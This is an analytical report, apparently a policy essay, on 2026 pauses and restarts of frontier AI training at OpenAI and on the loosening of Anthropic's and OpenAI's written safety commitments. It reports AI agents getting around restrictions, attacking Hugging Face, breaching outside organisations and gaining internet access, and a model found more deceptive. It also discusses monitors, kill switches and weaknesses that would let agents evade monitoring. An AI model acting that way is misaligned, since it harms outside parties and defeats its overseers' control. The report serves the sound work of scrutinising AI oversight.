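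Developers can reasonably object to setting numerical thresholds far in advance. Buhl and colleagues argue that highly specific promises may not suit future systems, because nobody understands those systems well and safeguards are changing quickly. A threshold chosen for a chatbot could be useless for an agent that works alone for days. But a developer can set the threshold on the day a pause begins, when it knows roughly what went wrong and hasn't yet seen the test results it will later use to justify a restart.

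### The restarts of 2026

| | Long-horizon model | August training pause | September training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unwanted actions during internal use | The Hugging Face attack and signs that a new model might be Critical | A model in training gained limited internet access |
| Restart | Several weeks before 20 July | After two weeks, but 28 August for the largest run | 1 October, after 11 days |
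| Condition stated in advance | None mentioned | More evidence of alignment and tested safeguards, with no pass mark | Confidence that extra safeguards were in place |
| Evidence published | A replay of past failures, without a miss rate | On 18 August, a description of new safeguards without test results | From 23 October, an account of tests and repairs, then some monitoring times |
| Outside check of the restart | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

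All three pauses were at OpenAI. The first concerned a model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that during limited internal use the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't anticipated, including getting around restrictions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

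OpenAI then recreated "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low severity. If the set had contained 30 serious actions and the monitor had caught every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still have been about 10%. According to a footnote, the model didn't necessarily repeat its bad behaviour in the replay. A run in which it behaved well didn't test whether the monitor would catch bad actions.

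A replay also tests the safeguards only against known failures, much as testing a new filter on old jailbreaks tends to overstate how well it works. OpenAI had better evidence from the weeks after it restored access, when it saw no serious circumvention. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the monitor would have detected any. OpenAI also adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less, which it said it did "without weakening" them. This was also a relaxation, and OpenAI gave no error rates for it.

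The restart seems defensible because OpenAI restored only limited access and monitored its use, but the case for it is a poor basis for wider claims. On 21 July, a day after describing the restart, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The forum critic noted that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its deployment safeguards for that evaluation. The argument for the restart covered only monitored internal use, so it gave no assurance about a test run without that monitoring.

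### August: a pause without a pass mark

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the Hugging Face attack contributed to the second pause, as did preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

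Those are sensible things to study, but OpenAI didn't say what result would have kept the run on hold. Outsiders can't tell whether ten days were enough, or whether the company would have restarted on 28 August regardless. OpenAI later mentioned that Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. Such a requirement would be a real condition for resuming if the company published the pass mark.

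The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. The company also reported great cost and delays to its research. These burdens are some evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously, because a company that cared only about appearances would probably have chosen less demanding safeguards.

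If the monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI described no comparable rule for ending a pause.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening for more capable models, not just as a reaction to the attack. If so, fixing whatever failed in July could not justify the restart by itself. OpenAI also needed evidence that the safeguards would hold against the stronger model the new run would produce.

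OpenAI had already restarted some work in stages. After the attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research, then decided task by task what could safely resume. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August, it reported that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had since resumed some of that work.

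A partial restart limits the damage if the argument for restarting is wrong, and the developer can learn from the work that resumes. But if the developer resumes the safest tasks first, a month without incidents is little evidence that the riskier tasks are safe. The developer should therefore write a separate argument for each stage of the restart.

### October: explained three weeks later

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, dates the disclosure to 23 October.

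During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It added that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that agents could exploit undetected with some effort, and the long-horizon model had been hard to contain because it was persistent.

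The discoveries show that the tests could find real flaws, so a later clean result would be some evidence that few remain. They also suggest that the system had many flaws, some of which the agents may have missed. Two teams can estimate the total by searching independently and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there were about 20, and the two teams together missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. In the statement as quoted, OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws the agents found or whether a second round of attacks on the repaired system found fewer.

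OpenAI later released more useful evidence about its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the September incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, the new system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face. The September alert is the stronger evidence because it came during a real incident rather than a test, but two detected incidents don't show how often the monitoring misses one.

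OpenAI had a good reason to delay publishing some details. Its tests had exposed a flaw in widely used software, and disclosing it before the maintainers released a fix would have helped attackers. That doesn't explain why OpenAI took 22 days to announce that it had resumed training, by which time criticism could no longer affect the decision to restart.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and has since left the company, argues that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026). The three restarts partly fit this criticism, because OpenAI justified each mainly by changes it made after an incident. But the September tests also searched for flaws that no incident had yet revealed, which is the kind of work he wants more of.

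### Did the October restart meet OpenAI's own guidelines?

Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

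The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part of the guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds for blocking the run. They should also attack their own test environments using versions of the model from the current run, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor the training live. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

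IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from a Chinese technology news site, reports that under OpenAI's proposed operating rules, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety argument, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers who run the training would answer for the argument in their performance reviews. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

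By OpenAI's account, the October restart followed much of the advice on containment. The company attacked its own systems, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring. It has also built a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. (Robinson mentions an incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent, so it would help to know how often OpenAI tests this one.)

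The central requirement, a written argument before training continues, is harder to confirm. OpenAI's October statement, as quoted in the press, mentions neither a safety case nor a manager with a veto, and it gives no alignment results, such as how often the model cheated or recognised a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to its next stage, but that doesn't establish that anyone wrote a safety case for 1 October.

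OpenAI may have written the restart document and kept it private, and much of it would be too sensitive to publish. OpenAI had described the guidelines as initial and still changing, so an incomplete document three days later wouldn't have broken a firm promise. Outsiders can say only that OpenAI reported doing much of the recommended security work but didn't publish an argument that this work was enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought the guidelines might not go far enough but would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried them out.

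### What METR and Redwood could check

Two outside safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had seen part of OpenAI's safeguards before either training restart was complete. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including ways agents could have avoided monitoring or exceeded their permissions.

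OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The fixes may well work, but readers have only OpenAI's statement as evidence. That statement also doesn't cover weaknesses outside the production safeguards.

The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Their findings therefore can't show that the August or October restart was unsafe, and OpenAI can't cite their visit as approval of either. To check a restart, somebody would have had to examine the repaired system before training resumed.

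The public also saw little of what they found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was able to state that, except where noted, no participating company had redacted further information important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the published summary is misleading, without revealing secrets. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

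### When the author also decides

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer assesses it and a decision-maker then uses it. They say the reviewer can work for the developer but is typically an independent third party. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November post says only that these bodies "may" review and oversee OpenAI's decisions about safeguards.

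A structured argument is useful even under this arrangement. An engineer who doubts a restart can challenge a particular claim, such as that the monitor raises an alarm before an agent can do damage, instead of a general feeling of confidence. A written scope makes it harder for managers to apply an old approval to a stronger model. If something goes wrong later, the company can also find out which claim was false. But critics of safety cases in other industries say these arguments can create a false sense of assurance, because a sound one is hard to write and review.

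A reviewer's approval is stronger evidence of safety the more often that reviewer would reject a bad argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider initially gives a restart a 50% chance of being adequately safe. If an internal reviewer approves 95% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, an approval raises that chance to 61%. If an independent reviewer approves 85% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, an approval raises it to 81%. The difference comes almost entirely from the independent reviewer's higher rejection rate for unsound arguments.

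Giving several managers a veto could make an internal review much stricter. If three managers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a bad argument, the argument would get past all of them only 12.5% of the time. But managers who read the same document and work towards the same launch date will tend to miss the same faults, and in the worst case three vetoes are no better than one.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman presented this as a normal product decision, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI acts on bad results when a safety problem also makes the product worse. It is weaker evidence of how the company would act during a paused training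 run, where stopping delays every later model and customers never see the flaw.

Outside review also varies in quality. Aurora, a driverless truck company, had the engineering firm Edge Case review its safety case for three months. The reviewers examined the structure of the argument and a representative sample of the evidence, then endorsed it, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the company says he did not choose the project or influence its findings. Still, someone outside Aurora had read the whole argument and given a verdict on it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November to complement its safety cases, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, more than six weeks after training had resumed.

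## Changes to written safety commitments

When a company rewrites its safety framework, outsiders can compare the old and new texts line by line and can usually read the company's reasons, whereas they rarely see the full argument for ending a pause. Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its framework in April 2025. Both companies have said that their rivals' behaviour may lead them to require less of themselves, but that doesn't settle whether requiring less is safe.

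### The exception for careless rivals

Anthropic built its policy on conditional promises. According to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), the company defined *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. It designed ASL-3 mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The company would pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready.

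The promise had an exception that grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version of the policy on, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic said it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

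An emergency of the first kind might never happen, but competitors with weaker safeguards are fairly common in this industry. The broader exception, which was the change that most weakened the promise to pause, was in a footnote. Anthropic describes the most notable changes in each version in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), but the long entry for version 2.0 (October 2024) doesn't mention the exception.

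Anthropic did list some other relaxations in that version, with reasons. For example, it extended the interval for retesting improved models from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late. The argument about thoroughness might justify the longer interval, which the delay alone wouldn't, but Anthropic gave no figures to show that testing had become less thorough.

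### The security change of May 2025

ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

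Anthropic justified the change by considering how each harm would happen. For weapons, it was most worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the other danger that ASL-3 security addressed, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

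This is an argument about risk, not new evidence, and its weakness is that theft could still matter even if jailbreaks are more likely. If 50 employees have the skill and access to steal the weights, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the company faces about a 1% chance of theft each year. It also can't recall stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak.

The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard before its launch, but a company that carefully checks its rules before declaring compliance would also tend to find mistakes in them at that point. If Anthropic's security already met the old wording on 14 May, the company gained nothing immediate from the change. Anthropic doesn't say in its changelog whether it did, and on its web page it calls the change a "minor revision".

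The 2025 change narrowed what Anthropic has to achieve before it can say that it meets ASL-3, but it doesn't show that the company stopped guarding against its own staff. Nothing in the change cancels the protections that Anthropic listed as planned in October 2024, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights. By 2026, Anthropic was recommending that the whole industry protect itself against malicious employees, including chief executives, once AI can automate research. It presents this as a recommendation, not as a promise of its own.

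### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
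| Pausing | Implied whenever Anthropic can't keep risks acceptable | Promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| A written case that the risks of misaligned models are acceptable | Required once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Replaced by a recommendation, with a higher threshold |
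| Public reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports that also assess overall risk |
| Plans for future safeguards | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's rewrite loosened what it had promised to do about future models. Williams and Freund emphasise that nothing in the table reduces protections on models already on sale in February. This distinguishes the rewrite from a narrowed filter, which would reduce protections on a model already in use.

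Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving *highly capable* models, which can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to try to match any single safeguard that a rival does better at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

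If Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart and one rival is careless, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all careful. This may well be the usual situation. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The second promise is also hard to trigger because it requires every relevant rival to have strong safeguards. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of having them, all four would have them only 41% of the time.

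The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Previously, it had to keep its safeguards in that case, because the exception applied only if it had reason to think a rival was careless. Version 3.0 doesn't require a delay unless Anthropic has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

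### What Risk Reports and the Roadmap provide

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must explain how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose the same one. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to existing danger, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether to approve it.

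The rules require outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic can also arrange reviews voluntarily, and the Trust has been able to request them since version 3.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article bylined jointly with a bot, describes METR's review of the August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic said its AI progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2", where 2 was the threshold for concern. METR had access to the full version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but readers of the public version couldn't tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.1.

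METR's review is good evidence that an outside reader can improve a Risk Report, because METR published a correction that no member of the public could have made. METR thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR also said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from passing on forecasts for future models.

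In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. It doesn't call them hard commitments, but it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't reach it, which is a rule against loosening goals under one kind of pressure. Anthropic has completed several goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters. It compared the system's findings with those of its bug bounty participants.

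That goal is demanding because it specifies an opponent to beat, but others are easier. Anthropic set a goal of launching ambitious security research projects, achieved it by April and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Launching a project mainly takes money and staff, and is little evidence of whether the company will be secure enough when it needs to be. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have made firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum level of spending on the Roadmap or a requirement for board approval before releasing the most capable models.

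### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The first three revisions mostly tightened or clarified it. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and version 3.2 gave the Trust its power over outside reviews. In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger Anthropic had in mind.

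Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, loosened some details. Anthropic previously had to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a fast-growing company. That is a real security concern, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

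The company also made its threshold for automated research harder to reach. Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its old pace. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing acceleration. To reach it, progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. This change makes sense if runaway acceleration is the only worry, but a company whose AI does half the work of building the next AI may already be hard for people to supervise, whether or not progress is speeding up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists this change with the others made since the previous report, which makes the history easier to follow.

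Anthropic soon reported that it had met the narrower threshold. According to Zinner, it told US financial regulators this on 10 November, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The statements can both be true, because only the earlier one was about a specific model. But Anthropic's promises to delay apply to highly capable models, so it isn't clear whether the announcement activates them. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

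In its prospectus, Anthropic discussed possible further policy updates intended to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

### Evidence, constraint and pressure

Anthropic gave unusually full reasons for version 3.0. Some concern what it had learned, others what no single company can do, and others its rivals and the political climate.

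Anthropic had learned that capability thresholds are much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had also learned that ASL-3 was feasible, having built better classifiers to comply with the standard at a reasonable cost.

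Neither finding shows that the old policy was stricter than the risk required, which it would need to show to justify loosening the policy. If a company can't tell whether its model is dangerous, it should be more cautious than if it knew the model was safe. The success of ASL-3 is a reason to keep it, as Anthropic did, and perhaps to expect that the next level would be achievable too. The evidence supports replacing fixed tests with written arguments about risk, but not dropping the promise to pause.

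Anthropic's second kind of reason is that no company can implement some safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that the highest level on its security scale, SL5, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. But the security standard that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations corresponds to the level below, SL4, and the quotation doesn't show that SL4 is impossible.

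Anthropic's argument that it can't meet the higher standards alone also has a gap. The old policy required Anthropic either to build the safeguards or to pause, and a company that can't be blamed for failing to build impossible safeguards can still pause. The argument therefore works only together with Anthropic's reason for not wanting to pause alone, which is that its rivals would carry on.

That reason is pressure in this report's sense, although Anthropic frames it as a safety reason. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It calls this a collective action problem and says it hasn't arisen yet but looks likely. It also cites a political climate that favours competitiveness over regulation, which makes a government less likely to force all developers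 to slow down together.

A notice from two weeks before the rewrite suggests that the old promises were about to become burdensome. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. However, Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its new models, whether or not they reached the threshold, and it published one such report on the day of the notice.

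### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a post. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large personal stake in the company. He acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally. He saw the rewrite mainly as correcting design flaws, and said he would always have expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

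According to Karnofsky, the purpose of such policies was to build agreement that could become regulation, not to make one company stop while others continued. Political support for slowing AI when necessary had fallen well short of his hopes. He also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic bad incentives. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold had ruinous consequences, the company would have a strong motive to decide that the model hadn't crossed it.

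Many readers had understood the old policy differently. One longtime critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast, and had encouraged him to hold Anthropic to it. Another critic said that people had chosen their careers because of the promise. Karnofsky agreed that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, but he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The first critic said Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent.

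The texts give some support to both sides. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 both open with the public commitment, which most people would take literally. But both also contain the exception for rivals, and Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. Defenders said the policy clearly stated when the company would pause but didn't guarantee that the company wouldn't change that rule. Critics replied that a commitment is worth nothing if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

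Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they agreed that the collective action problem is real, and they valued the information in the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new transparency.

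The dispute continued in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting Anthropic's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions very strictly. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't give outsiders a rule to hold it to when it would have to give up more.

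### Is an honest weaker promise better?

Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its models added. The third option, which they prefer and Anthropic chose, was to drop the promise, openly explain why, and introduce other measures such as the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

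The strength of this argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. Suppose that a pause at the critical moment would add 10 units of safety, that breaking the promise would reduce safety by 2 because governments and employees had relied on it, and that the honest weaker promise would add 1. If q is the chance that the company keeps the strong promise, the expected value of that promise is 10q − 2(1 − q), which is greater than 1 whenever q is above 25%. On these invented numbers, the strong promise can be better even if the company would probably break it. To prefer the weaker one, a reader has to believe that Anthropic was very unlikely to pause, or that a broken promise would do much more damage.

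The promise itself also affects the chance that a company will pause. As Williams and Freund recognise, a company that has publicly promised to pause faces consequences if it doesn't. Once it withdraws the promise, it can carry on without the embarrassment of breaking it, and the prediction that it wouldn't have paused becomes harder to test.

Anthropic also had a fourth option, which was to keep its promise, publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap, and require a public explanation and a board vote before using the exception. This wouldn't have removed the temptation to understate the added danger, but version 3.0 doesn't remove it either. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with its rivals' models, if the board and the Trust agree.

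Later events give some support to Karnofsky's point about incentives. In November, Anthropic declared the research threshold met, based on expectations and before any released model had clearly reached it. Under the old policy, this declaration would have placed a much heavier burden on the company, which might have waited. However, Anthropic made the declaration in an amended prospectus, and investors can sue a company that leaves a major risk out of a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Securities law may therefore explain the candour as much as the new policy does.

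Anthropic still delays some work. According to Mathur, it announced on 30 November that it had postponed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The delay shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and nobody outside the company could have insisted on it.

Eleven days earlier, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei had made a promise that sounded much like the one the company had dropped. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He made no exception for what rivals might do. In the written policy, Anthropic says that it can't promise to meet its industry-wide safety recommendations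 alone. If the two conflict, the policy is the better guide to what the company thinks it has agreed to, because only the policy specifies when Anthropic should delay. The speech may still make rushing harder to justify, especially now that shareholders will press the company for profits.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes an exception. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

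Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised OpenAI, took the revision as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. The clause does make competition a permitted reason, but OpenAI can't use it merely because a rival is winning customers. OpenAI must also announce when it uses the clause, which Anthropic's old footnote didn't clearly require of Anthropic.

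The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival can be easy to meet, because almost any safeguard is enough if the rival has none. The least careful developer can therefore set the minimum standard for everyone with a similar clause. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, if OpenAI applies it properly. Suppose that a rival's unguarded model gives an attacker a 10% chance of success. If OpenAI's model would fail on the same problems, removing its safeguards adds no risk. If it gives the attacker an independent 10% chance, the total rises to 19%, so the second release adds almost as much danger as the first. OpenAI would therefore need to test how much risk its model adds, because showing that the rival's model exists would not be enough.

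OpenAI itself judges whether loosening a safety constraint would meaningfully increase risk, and the framework doesn't define a meaningful increase. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that a rival's model has already created the risk. Publishing a comparison of the two models, checked by an outside group, would make the clause much harder to abuse.

OpenAI justified its 2026 restarts mainly by repairs to its own systems, and the clause on rivals played no visible part. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company set out to rewrite its safety rules. The clause is worth checking in any new version, because deleting a single condition, such as the duty to announce, could weaken it considerably.

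### What an admission of pressure proves

A company that says its rivals influenced a decision is usually telling the truth, since the admission invites criticism. Anthropic's admission leaves little doubt that its promise to pause would have lasted longer in a less competitive market, but it is weaker evidence of which pressure mattered. A company would write about collective action whether it feared that careless developers would take the lead or that it would lose revenue, and the first fear is more respectable to admit.

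Whether the relaxation is safe depends on how the risk of continuing compares with the risk of pausing, and neither company has published that comparison. Suppose that Anthropic would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by continuing with imperfect safeguards. If pausing would make it fall behind and give less careful companies more influence, adding 3 points, Anthropic should continue. If falling behind would add only 1 point, it should pause. Anthropic's argument is sound only in the first case, but it gives no estimate of either number in its policy.

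Anthropic has some evidence that its influence matters. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. If other companies follow a leading developer's example that readily, Anthropic would lose some influence by falling behind. But the companies that copied its strict promises can also copy its looser ones, so the relaxation could do harm beyond its effect on Anthropic's own models.

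## Testimony, internal records and timing as evidence of motive

Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason for rewriting its safety policy, but few companies admit to pressure so openly. Critics who suspect pressure at other companies look for evidence in court documents, statements by current and former staff, and the timing of the changes. Much of this evidence comes from people in a dispute with the company, so its value depends on how much they could see and whether anyone else confirms it.

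### How OpenAI's rules on self-harm changed

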